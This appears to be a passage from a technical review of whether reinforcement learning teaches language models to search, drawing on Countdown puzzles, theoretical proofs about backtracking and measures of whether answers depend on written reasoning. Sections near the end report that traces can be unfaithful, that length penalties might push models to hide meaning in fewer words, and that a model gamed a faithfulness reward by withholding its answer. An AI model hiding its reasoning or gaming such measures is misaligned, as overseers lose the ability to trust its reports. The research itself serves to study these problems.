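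Pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell, so the model succeeded more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts. Overfitting may explain part of the later decline, since after step 150 pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. The decline also depends on the algorithm. Of the six compared, three (including PPO) matched the base model or very slightly exceeded it at k = 256 on new problems. There is therefore stronger evidence that training failed to widen the range of problems the model could solve than that it narrowed that range.

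Later work on ordinary mathematics training mostly agrees. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared the questions models could solve within a fixed number of attempts before and after training, and found more losses than gains. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. But it succeeded on them 23.5 per cent of the time, so none of them was likely to test the limits of what it could do.

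### Longer training and combined skills

Those results come from fairly short training on problems that the base models could often solve. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, for the opposite claim that, with enough training, a model can solve some problems its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. This does not directly contradict Yue and colleagues, who trained for 450 steps and left open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base. But their curve was falling, so longer training alone is not enough to explain the difference.

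A second line of argument concerns skills that a model has separately but has not learned to combine. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that change text strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function through fine-tuning. In the second stage, they showed the model only the names, as in func_2(func_16(x)), without the definitions, and rewarded it for correct outputs. They tested combinations of functions that were not used in this second stage.

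Rewarding the model for single functions raised its accuracy on them to about 90 per cent, but its accuracy on three nested functions stayed near zero. Rewarding it for nested pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5 to about 30 per cent, and on four from 1 to 15 per cent, although it had not trained on either. This may explain why *OMEGA* (2025), which rewarded mathematical skills in isolation, found that they did not reliably carry over to problems combining them.

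Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which, like STaR, trains a model on its own correct answers. Trained on the same pairs of functions, the model never scored above 2.6 per cent on problems with three. Abdulsalam and colleagues offer a reason for this kind of difference. Imitation copies a successful answer whole, including any faulty steps, while GRPO also uses failed answers and weakens habits that are more common in them than in successful answers to the same problem.

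Yuan and colleagues call the sharpening result a "reranking illusion". They argue that when the base model can already solve most of a benchmark's problems, training provides little incentive to learn anything new, and the average score hides gains on the few problems that need a new skill. Reinforcement learning substantially raised pass@k on their hardest combinations, where the base model's pass@k was close to zero.

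Working out nested functions in a given order involves no search, because the model never has to choose what to try. The study's transfer test comes closer to requiring search. After training on strings, a model that already had the separate skills for Countdown reached 35 per cent on the study's third level of Countdown, without any reward for combining those skills in that game.

Abdulsalam and colleagues removed the uncertainty about pretraining by training a transformer from scratch on single steps of a system for rewriting symbols. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens. The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit within that limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts.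 Checking every step with a program showed that the model had learned to merge steps. For example, if ae becomes c and bc becomes a, it could go straight from bae to a.

This is strong evidence that reward can produce a procedure absent from the training data, but the result depends on the token limit. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved the same problems one step at a time. The new procedure also shortens a calculation rather than trying alternatives.

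Other studies find limits to what reward can add. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models fine-tuned to reason only forwards or only backwards levelled off at about 60 and 50 per cent on longer problems. A model taught both directions did better because reinforcement learning taught it which to use for each type of problem, but it did not learn a third way of reasoning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for writing simulation programs learned to combine skills but stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand tested models on combinations of small operations on grids. They conclude from pass@64 that reinforcement learning maintains the ability to combine operations but does not extend it to deeper combinations than fine-tuning taught.

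### Countdown solutions as expression trees

Countdown allows a more detailed test, because a program can determine both whether a solution works and how it is built. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) treat each solution as a tree, with the last operation at the top and the given numbers at the ends of the branches. They replace the numbers with letters and merge equivalent forms, so (A + B) + C and C + (A + B) count as one pattern. The expression 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3 becomes A × B ÷ C + D. This gives 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four, 558 for five and 3,494 for six.

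Each pattern's tree also has a shape. In A × B ÷ C + D, the final addition joins a part with three numbers to a part with one, so the tree is left-heavy. A tree that joins two pairs is balanced, and A/(B − C/D) is right-heavy because the larger part comes second.

The existing datasets cover these patterns very unevenly. The usual method builds random expressions and keeps those with a whole-number result from 1 to 99. There are 120 ways to generate A + B + C + D but only one way to generate A/(B − C/D). When the numbers are drawn from the same range, additions and subtractions also give a whole number in that range about half the time, compared with about 5 per cent for multiplications and divisions. In 10,000 puzzles sampled from TinyZero's dataset, 18 of the 114 patterns for three and four numbers never appeared. Two other generators, including the one from Stream of Search, reject any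 expression with a fraction as an intermediate result. That rules out puzzles such as making 24 from 8, 3, 8 and 3, where the solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3).

A model can therefore score well on the usual data by being good at addition and subtraction. Park and colleagues corrected this by choosing each pattern first and then looking for numbers that fit it, generating up to 4,000 puzzles per pattern. This produced 418,619 training puzzles and 1,140 test puzzles, with ten test puzzles for each pattern. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TinyZero's dataset instead, it failed to learn most of the four-number patterns reliably.

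They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers, using GRPO and the usual reward for format and correctness. They tested the models on those puzzle sizes and on puzzles with five and six numbers. The table gives pass@32 before and after training.

| Numbers in the puzzle | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | 0.42 → 1.00 | 0.66 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 1.00 |
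| 4 (in training) | 0.00 → 0.93 | 0.20 → 0.94 | 0.36 → 0.98 |
| 5 (new) | 0.02 → 0.68 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.75 |
| 6 (new) | 0.01 → 0.41 | 0.00 → 0.45 | 0.02 → 0.45 |

The trained models solved many puzzles larger than any used in training, but not reliably. Their average accuracy was 36 to 46 per cent on puzzles with five numbers and 10 to 18 per cent on puzzles with six.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. They leave out unstable runs, the six-number results come from one run per model, and the 7-billion-parameter model's results come from just before its training reward began to fall. By the end of training, that model's pass@32 on five numbers had dropped to 0.61.

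The smaller models also tended to get stuck early on, when they learned to collect the format reward and stopped writing out any reasoning. In some runs they later started reasoning again and their accuracy rose. Starting with larger groups of answers made this recovery more likely. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in all three runs when it trained only on four-number puzzles, but in none of the three when it trained only on three-number puzzles.

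A gain at k = 32 is more informative than a gain at k = 1, but it does not settle the dispute. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@32 of 0.08 on five numbers. If all the puzzles were equally hard for it, its pass@1,024 would be about 0.93, well above the trained model's 0.75 at k = 32. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but the table does not show by how much.

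Park and colleagues suspect that the base models were mostly guessing. They estimate that ten random guesses per answer would succeed about 10 per cent of the time with three numbers and 5 per cent with four. The second estimate looks too high. Four numbers can form up to 2,304 distinct expressions, so ten guesses at a puzzle with one solution would succeed only about 0.4 per cent of the time. If most puzzles have only a few distinct solutions, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's 2 per cent success rate was already better than chance.

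### Patterns left out of training

A model can solve a puzzle with more numbers by repeating steps it has already learned, so Park and colleagues also tested whether a model could produce a kind of solution missing from its training. They removed every puzzle built from the pattern A/B + C, along with those built from 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it after one step. They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest.

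The model answered every test puzzle 1,024 times before training and 1,024 times after. Each pattern had ten test puzzles, so the model had 10,240 chances at each stage to use each removed pattern correctly. The table shows six of the 15 removed patterns. "Correct uses" counts a pattern's correct uses only in answers to puzzles built from it, and "all uses" counts its appearances in answers to any puzzle.

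| Removed pattern | Base: correct uses | Base: all uses | Trained: correct uses | Trained: all uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 1,335 | 5,631 | 5,705 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 914 | 7,159 | 9,897 |
| (A − B)/C + D | 107 | 11,018 | 269 | 6,358 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 18 | 619 | 2,445 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 19 | 438 | 3,918 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 29 | 21 | 582 |

The base model could already write all of these patterns, but it rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. It wrote (A − B)/C + D more than 11,000 times and was right 107 times on the puzzles built from it. After training, the model wrote that pattern less often but used it correctly more than twice as often. It had mainly learned when to use each pattern, which is close to choosing what to try next in a search.

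The base model was correct on A/B + C about 1.2 per cent of the time, so the gain would probably have counted as sharpening an existing ability in a pass@k test with a few hundred attempts. Sharpening is harder to argue for the three patterns the base model never used correctly, although (A/B + C)/D remained very rare even after training.

The paper states that the model received no training signal on the removed patterns. Because the checker rewards any correct expression, that is true only if none of the remaining puzzles could also be solved with a removed pattern. A stricter experiment would also find and remove any such puzzles. Park and colleagues consider their results compatible with both sharpening and discovery.

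### Expressions whose complex part comes last

Some patterns remained harder than others after training. Balanced four-number patterns were the easiest, as expected, since their two halves can be worked out separately. Among unbalanced patterns, right-heavy ones were generally harder than left-heavy ones, although both involve the same number of operations.

Park and colleagues attribute this to what they call a lookahead bottleneck. To write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), a model has to commit to "8 ÷" before writing the part in brackets. Dividing 8 by that part gives 24 only if the remaining numbers can make one third. In a left-heavy expression, the model has already written the complex part when it chooses the final operation.

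Given how much the runs differed, only the smallest model shows a clear gap between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns in its final results. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an answer that ended in a division, it was right 77 per cent of the time for left-heavy patterns and 61 per cent for right-heavy ones. For the 3-billion-parameter model the figures were 77 and 76 per cent, and for the largest they were 83 and 80. With subtraction, the largest model did slightly better on the right-heavy patterns.

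Two further experiments tested the explanation. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote its answers in prefix notation, which puts each operation before both of its parts, as in div(add(1, 2), 3). The model then has to choose the operation early whatever the pattern's shape, and the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns mostly disappeared. This fits the explanation, although this model's final gap was already small in ordinary notation.

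In the second, the researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on correct answers with no reasoning. It learned the four-number patterns in the opposite order, with right-heavy ones first. This model also had to write from left to right, so that constraint alone does not explain the difficulty with right-heavy patterns. The difficulty probably comes from exploration, because if a model rarely produces a correct right-heavy expression while sampling, reinforcement learning has few of them to reward. The paper therefore goes further than its evidence when it calls the bottleneck fundamental to models that write one token at a time. The comparison used a single run, and its standard of reliability was lower because the fine-tuned model learned few patterns well.

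The lookahead result suggests that planning an expression before writing it is a weak point, at least for the smallest model. It does not show that a model that succeeds has searched inside the network. The model may have worked out 3 − 8 ÷ 3 earlier in its trace and copied the pieces into the right order, or it may have learned a rule of thumb about when division is likely to help. The fine-tuned model, which wrote no reasoning, had a pass@32 of 0.82 on four-number puzzles, but that score alone is not enough to tell whether it searched internally or used a collection of such rules.

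### Measurements that separate the two explanations

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that we cannot tell whether reinforcement learning adds search ability or amplifies what was there until we have measured the base model. Qu proposes measuring whether the model produces complete solutions within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can perform each component skill on its own. Models that had mastered every component could still fail to improve if complete solutions never appeared during training.

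*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example with chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3 per cent. After a short period of fine-tuning on combinations, accuracy was about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50.

These measurements allow for a mixed outcome, in which strengthening a skill on easier problems produces a new ability on harder ones. Yuan and colleagues seem to have found this. Their model could already combine two functions some of the time, and the reward strengthened that skill. The skill then worked on problems with three and four functions, where the model had almost always failed before.

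If reinforcement learning only strengthens what the base model can already do, the trained model should improve only on puzzles that the base model solves often enough for training to pick up. If it adds search ability, the trained model should improve on puzzles that the base model solves far less often than that, using patterns that the reward never reinforced. Testing this on Countdown would require many more than 32 base-model attempts per puzzle, an estimate of how often random guessing succeeds, and a training set with no puzzles that the removed patterns could solve.

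Automatic checks of the attempts in each trace, from both the base and trained models, could also show whether training improved the search or only lengthened the list of guesses. They would compare how many different expressions a model tries before finding a solution with how many it would need if it tried them in random order. In the earlier example with 25, 30, 3 and 4, about one expression in 480 reaches the target, so 50 random guesses would succeed roughly 10 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues' trained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 82 per cent of four-number puzzles in a single answer of at most 1,024 tokens, enough for only dozens of attempts. Unless its puzzles had far more solutions than this example, the model must have been choosing expressions much better than chance.

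## Proofs that outcome reward can teach backtracking

Experiments on Countdown can show that a model searches better after training, but not exactly how the reward caused the change, because nobody can follow every update inside a pretrained language model. Theorists have therefore studied much smaller systems, where they can calculate the effect of each update and prove what training produces.

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, compare learning from reward with learning from worked examples. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and SFT for supervised fine-tuning.)

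### A graph with dead ends

They represent reasoning as a walk through a graph. The walk starts at a source and soon reaches a fork with W branches. Each branch has K stages and ends in a leaf, and one of the W leaves is the target. Each stage consists of two points joined by L parallel edges, and a single edge leads from each stage to the next.

The model's policy is a table that gives the probabilities of the possible next moves, including turning round, for each edge and direction of travel. These probabilities depend only on the model's last step, so they are the same whichever leaf is the target.

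Pretraining teaches the model which moves are legal and makes them all equally likely. If L is 5, five of the six edges at the start of a stage lead across it, so a model going forward continues with probability 5/6. At the far side, five edges lead back and only one leads on, so it continues with probability 1/6. A model returning to the fork also has one likely and one unlikely step per stage.

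In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step. A walk ends only when it reaches the target.

### Why shortest paths do not teach retreat

The supervised model trains on shortest paths from the source to a leaf, which only go forward. Each update changes a row of the table in proportion to how often that row's situation appears in the training data. The rows for going forward therefore approach certainty, while the rows for going back never change.

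After this training, the model always walks to the end of the branch it enters. If that leaf is the wrong one, it has to retreat through K stages, and whenever it turns forward by mistake, it goes all the way back to the leaf. With K = 3 and L = 5, it retreats without such a mistake about once in 370 attempts.

The model trained on reward generates its own walks, so it visits wrong branches and has to leave them. In each situation, the update raises the probability of the move that leaves fewer steps to the target on average. When the model is going forward, that move is always to continue.

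The best move is less obvious for a model going back. If it has come from a wrong leaf, it should leave the branch, but if it turned round too early, the target may still be further down the branch. Early in training, the second case can be so common in the middle of a branch that the reward strengthens the wrong move. But the model is also learning not to turn round early, so eventually a model going back has almost always come from a wrong leaf, and its direction records that the leaf failed. Wei and Kim prove that all the probabilities of continuing in the same direction, whether forwards or backwards, then rise towards 1.

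In the paper's analysis, the expected search time is of order WK for the rewarded model and W·L^K for the supervised one. With W = K = 3 and L = 5, these expressions are 9 and 375, up to constants. The expected number of steps can also be calculated from the paper's formulas, and is shown here for L = 5.

| Branches and stages | Pretrained only | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
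| W = K = 3 | 437 | 3,181 | 35 |
| W = K = 15 | 50,141 | about 430 trillion | 899 |

A simulation of the larger graph agrees with the last figure. The proof shows only that the supervised model's time is at least of order W·L^K. In the proof's recurrence, each added stage multiplies the time by (L + 1)²/L, or 7.2 when L is 5, so the time grows faster than this lower bound.

Training on shortest paths also made the model slower than it was after pretraining. The pretrained model reverses direction so often that it usually leaves a wrong branch before reaching the end, so its search time grows only as about the square of K. After fine-tuning, search time grows exponentially because the training improved the forward moves but left backtracking unchanged. Fine-tuning small language models on Countdown solutions without backtracks had a similar but milder effect.

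This result counts as sharpening rather than discovery, since the pretrained model could already make every move. But that model would go straight to the end of a three-stage branch and straight back only about once in 139,000 tries. Reward training improves each step separately, so the whole trip becomes routine without first having to happen by chance.

### Teaching a base model from the rewarded model's walks

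Wei and Kim's third result concerns fine-tuning the pretrained model on walks generated by the rewarded model. The fine-tuned model's search time also falls to order WK, because these walks include retreats from wrong leaves. In a further simulation, they gave the supervised model examples of the correct move for a random share of the backward situations, and it searched faster as that share increased.

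Imitation can therefore teach backtracking, as it did in Stream of Search, but only if the examples include failures. Reward removes the need to supply failed attempts in this setting, because the model produces them itself.

### The length penalty and the missing memory

In the proof, every walk continues until it reaches the target, so every walk earns the same reward of 1. Because this reward is constant, it has no effect on training, and the whole training signal comes from the length penalty. Without the penalty, or some other limit on the walk, the model would learn nothing.

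Wei and Kim expect that a maximum length could replace the penalty, because slow walks would then fail. They combined the two in a PPO simulation, with a penalty of only 0.0003 per step and a limit of twice the model's current average search time. The model learned the same efficient policy. This setup is closer to the Countdown experiments, which usually have no explicit length penalty but cut off answers at a fixed number of tokens.

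The setup also avoids the problem of groups with no correct answer, because every walk in the graph eventually succeeds and its length always provides some information.

The exponential gap depends on the model's lack of memory. Wei and Kim also consider a program that stops the model from using any edge twice in the same direction. This reduces the supervised model's search time to order WKL, or 45 in the small example, compared with 9 for the rewarded model. A language model's trace gives it at least some of this memory, and the model can return to an earlier choice by writing down the numbers it had at that point instead of reversing every step. A Countdown model trained only on clean solutions may still search badly, but there is little reason to expect an exponential slowdown.

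Some of the other simplifications seem less important, because in simulations reward training also produced efficient backtracking on graphs with branches of different lengths and in a one-layer transformer that started out following the same table.

### A hidden tree and a policy that remembers

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer that has the memory the table lacks. The transformer reads the full history of its moves and observations while searching a tree it cannot see. Each node has either k children or none, and the goal is hidden at one of the leaves. At every step the transformer observes which node it is at and whether that node is internal, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can then move down to any child or up to the parent.

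The model receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An attempt ends if the model makes an illegal move, such as repeating an action at the same node. So although there is no length penalty, the model cannot prolong an attempt by retrying the same actions.

Yang and colleagues first show that such a transformer can carry out depth-first search with two attention heads, components that look up earlier parts of the history. The first head finds the actions already tried at the current node and makes them less likely. The second makes going up more likely from a wrong leaf and less likely from an internal node. Suppose a model at a node with three children tries the second child and reaches a wrong leaf. It goes up, finds that child in its history, and chooses between the other two. When all three have failed, the first head suppresses every downward move so strongly that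 the model goes up, even though the second head makes going up less likely there.

They then prove that training can produce this mechanism from parameters that all start at zero. Training begins on trees with a single level below the root, where random moves often reach the goal. The model learns to return from wrong leaves and avoid repeating itself, but its success rate on deeper trees still falls by a factor of about k with each extra level. It has not had to go up from an internal node during training, because in a one-level tree one of the root's children is always the goal.

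The model learns this last skill on two-level trees, then succeeds almost every time on deeper trees, up to a maximum depth fixed in advance and wherever the goal is. This is stronger evidence of a general procedure than success on the training trees alone. The result is also closer to search as defined here than the graph result is, because the model uses its failures to decide which child to try next.

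However, much of the procedure is built into the architecture. Yang and colleagues set most entries of the attention matrices to zero, so that one head can compare only nodes and the other only labels. In the second stage, they also freeze most of the parameters and train only those that still need to change. The proof shows that training on reward can set the strength of the connections that remain, but not that it would produce the same split between heads in an ordinary transformer.

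The proof assumes a large k, but the simulations used trees with three children per node. Training ran for 1,000 updates on one-level trees and 49,600 on two-level trees. The learned parameters broadly matched the predicted pattern.

Yang and colleagues also consider trees where the goal is more likely to lie under some children than others. The fastest successful policy tries the most likely child first. An undiscounted reward does not favor that order, because every policy that always finds the goal earns the same reward. Yang and colleagues prove that if the reward shrinks slightly with each step, the best policy searches children in order of likelihood, but they rely on simulations to show that training finds this policy.

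### Why the training problems must include easy ones

Easy problems, such as the shallow trees used at the start of training, can be necessary rather than just convenient. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for one setting. The model is given the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, along with a starting point on one of them, and must name the end of that chain. It can write any number of intermediate points, and the first chain end it writes counts as its answer. It earns a reward of 1 if that end is correct, with no penalty for length.

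Under a standard conjecture about computational complexity, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for chains of every length in a single step, so the model has to write out intermediate points. It could walk straight along the chain, but it could also earn almost full reward by wandering, mostly backwards, until it reached the correct end.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the training problems start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to walk straight forward from starting points at any distance. If every problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

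A model that jumps to a random place is equally likely to finish at either end, so its reward doesn't depend on whether its other steps were good. If the chance of a jump is 10 per cent per step, the model completes a three-step walk without one 73 per cent of the time, but a 50-step walk only about 0.5 per cent of the time. The model learns to take reliable steps on short problems and can then use them on long ones.

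In this proof, the model learns not to backtrack. Every point before the end has exactly one correct next step, so turning back always wastes steps, and training makes it rarer. Outcome reward can therefore strengthen or remove backtracking, depending on whether the task has dead ends.

The proof assumes a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, in which only one part is trained. The model must also start with a slight preference for going forward, much as a language model needs some initial success on a puzzle. The theorem excludes problems of intermediate difficulty, although Ran-Milo and colleagues found in experiments that training works when such problems are included.

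They also tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. The table gives the model's accuracy on problems of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mixture of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mixture of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did much better on the hardest problems after training on a mixture that left them out than after training on them alone. A Llama model showed the same pattern. Greater variety in the mixture explains at most part of the benefit, because easy problems still helped when the researchers held the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems constant. However, 52.9 per cent is not the complete failure that the paper describes. Training only on very easy problems did not work.

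In a version where the relevant variables formed a single chain, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model as tracing the chain back from the question and then calculating forwards. This plan is efficient but involves no trial and error, so the experiment supports the claim about easy problems more than any claim about search.

### What the proofs take for granted

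| | Wei and Kim | Yang and colleagues | Ran-Milo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Table of next moves that ignores the target | Transformer with two specialized attention heads | One-layer transformer with simplified attention |
| Starting behaviour | All legal moves equally likely | All moves equally likely | Slight preference for going forward |
| Training problems | One graph, with each leaf equally often the target | Trees with one level, then two | Chains, with enough short problems |
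| Reward | 1 for the target, minus a penalty per step | 1 for the goal; a repeated move ends the attempt | 1 for the correct end |
| Learned behaviour | Go to the end of a branch, then straight back | Try each child once, then go up | Go straight forward |

All three proofs also use exact average updates, whereas real training estimates them from a limited number of sampled answers. Simulations with sampled attempts gave similar results in each case, but the simulated tasks had far fewer possible moves than a language model has.

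The largest difference from Countdown is how the model finds out that an attempt has failed. In the graph, a wrong leaf has only one exit, so the model turns round without recognizing a mistake, and an outside checker stops the walk at the target. In the hidden tree, a label identifies each wrong leaf. A Countdown model has to calculate the value of its own expression, compare it with the target and decide whether to continue. An arithmetic slip like the one in Mini-R1's trace cannot occur in any of the systems in the proofs. The proofs show how reward can teach a model what to do after a reliable sign of failure, but not how the model learns to produce that sign itself.

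## Whether the search happens in the written reasoning or inside the network

A Countdown model has to detect its own failed attempts. It could do this in the text it writes or in its internal activations, and the difference matters for any claim about learned search.

Suppose a model writes five attempts, rejects four and answers with the fifth. The written attempts may carry out the search, so that the model could not have found the answer without them. Alternatively, the model may have found the answer inside the network, with the written attempts only accompanying that computation. Or the model may still write attempts because training once rewarded answers that contained them. The text could look the same in all three cases, so reading traces or counting backtracks is not enough to tell them apart.

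A correct answer also does not show whether the search happened in the written reasoning or inside the network. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a trace can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid derivation of it.

### Reasoning that outlives its use

Caleb Biddulph argues in a blog post, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, that many traces contain reasoning the model no longer uses. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in rewarded answers, whether or not it helped to produce them. Early in training, explicit reasoning may make a correct answer more likely, so it becomes more common. Meanwhile, the model may be learning to get the answer straight from the prompt. Once it can, useful reasoning gets no more reward than irrelevant text, so the reward no longer pushes the model to improve the trace or drop it.

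The main evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Arditi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject loan applicants, rewarding it for following a simple hidden rule, such as approving all Canadians. The model learned such rules but rarely mentioned the deciding attribute in its reasoning. When Arditi later made a trained model answer without any reasoning, its accuracy fell from 99.5 to 73.6 per cent, or to 81.3 per cent if the prompt no longer asked for an analysis. Biddulph concludes that the model mostly didn't need its written reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

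That reading is generous. If guessing would score 50 per cent, the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over chance, so the trace may still have helped it answer. The task also involves no search, because the model only has to look up one fact about the applicant. Picking one of thousands of possible expressions without writing anything down is much harder.

The experiments support the claim that training rewards whatever goes along with success. In one version the rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, and in another it was to approve those with a negative one. A model that mentions income will usually favour people who have more of it, which helps under the first rule and hurts under the second. In general, the model tended to mention an attribute more often after training if mentioning it had gone with correct answers beforehand, and less often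 if it had gone with wrong ones.

A commenter on the post suspected that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if training penalized length. Biddulph agreed this would probably work, but warned that it could lead a model to hide more meaning in fewer words. Countdown experiments usually lack such a penalty, so useless attempts could remain in the written reasoning.

### Measuring whether the answer depends on the trace

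Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much models rely on their traces. They cut a trace off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. With the whole trace, this probability is p_T. The causal importance of the reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between the two:

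CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, this answer or any other, and the divergence is zero if the probabilities are equal. Suppose the probability of this answer is 0.1 for the first 80 per cent of a trace and 0.9 from then on. With natural logarithms, JS(0.1, 0.9) is about 0.37, so the CIR is about 0.29. If the probability is already 0.9 after the first token, the CIR is zero, because the model had settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. A model that finds its solution by writing out attempts should have a high CIR.

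The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the trace is clear to another model. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. They call this a permissive test because a trace can pass even if some steps are missing.

They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks separately. The tasks came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. Each run used GRPO, 20,000 puzzles and eight answers per puzzle, and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

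Countdown was one of the tasks on which causal importance rose, meaning that the answer came to depend more on the trace as training went on. So although leftover reasoning is common after outcome reinforcement learning, it does not seem to be the main pattern on Countdown.

Some of the other traces no longer contained any reasoning. After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" signs, a Llama model's whole trace was "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's example of the required format.

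### Training the same model to answer directly

To test whether the written reasoning affected accuracy, Yu and colleagues trained the same model again on each task but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote reasoning scored on average 5 percentage points lower than those that answered immediately. On tasks where either measure had ended high, reasoning improved accuracy by 18 points.

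The first result does not show that the models searched internally. They may have learned rules of thumb instead. Some answers, such as a whole grid of numbers, also take many tokens to write, which gives the models many forward passes.

It also doesn't show that reasoning was useless for those tasks. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, including a small version of Sudoku and a set of problems from the board game Go. They fine-tuned the model on a few traces written by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The traces explained how to solve the puzzles, but the fine-tuning left out the final answers. The table gives the approximate averages at the end of training.

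| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 per cent without the expert traces, but reached 50 to 63 per cent with the larger sets of traces. Written reasoning could therefore help with these puzzles, but the model had not learned to reason usefully from reward alone. This matches what happened when Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama on Countdown.

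The other remedy needs no expert. Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its trace, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring. A model rewarded for causal importance could also learn to earn that reward by withholding its answer until the end of the trace. A run with either extra reward no longer tests what outcome reward does by itself.

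### Why a high score is not proof of written search

A high CIR shows that the model needs its trace, but not that it needs the trace's content. Cutting a trace short removes words and also forward passes in which the network could have been calculating something else. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 paper by researchers at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats internal computation behind meaningless filler as one of several faults a trace can have, and tests its measures of these faults on models deliberately trained to show them.

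Experiments on Countdown provide some evidence against the filler explanation. Llama did no better after priming with placeholder tokens than without priming, although it might have needed more training to make use of them. A direct test would be to replace a trained model's failed attempts with the same number of dots, or with attempts at a different puzzle. If accuracy did not fall, the content of the attempts would not matter.

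### How a Countdown model checks its attempts

The best evidence about what happens inside a Countdown model comes from Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They used TinyZero's code to train Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles with three or four numbers, rewarding it for correctness and format.

By the end of training, nearly all the model's traces were lists of attempts, each followed by a verdict in brackets. For example, given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it tried four combinations and marked each "(not 28)". It then wrote 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 and marked it "(this works)". In one of the rejected attempts, it miscalculated 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6, but the verdict was still right. Because the traces were uniform, the researchers could examine the network just before it gave a verdict.

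They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations at one layer, to predict whether the model had found a solution. The probes used activations from just after the model wrote a result and before it opened the bracket. After the first few layers, their accuracy was usually above 90 per cent, so the network represents the verdict before writing it.

Adding the direction found by a probe to the activations could change the model's verdict. In one example, the numbers were 3, 87 and 38 and the target was 46. The altered model wrote 87 − 38 + 3 = 52, followed by "Yes, we got it!", and submitted that expression. Lee and colleagues give too few such examples to show how reliably this works.

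### Removing the check

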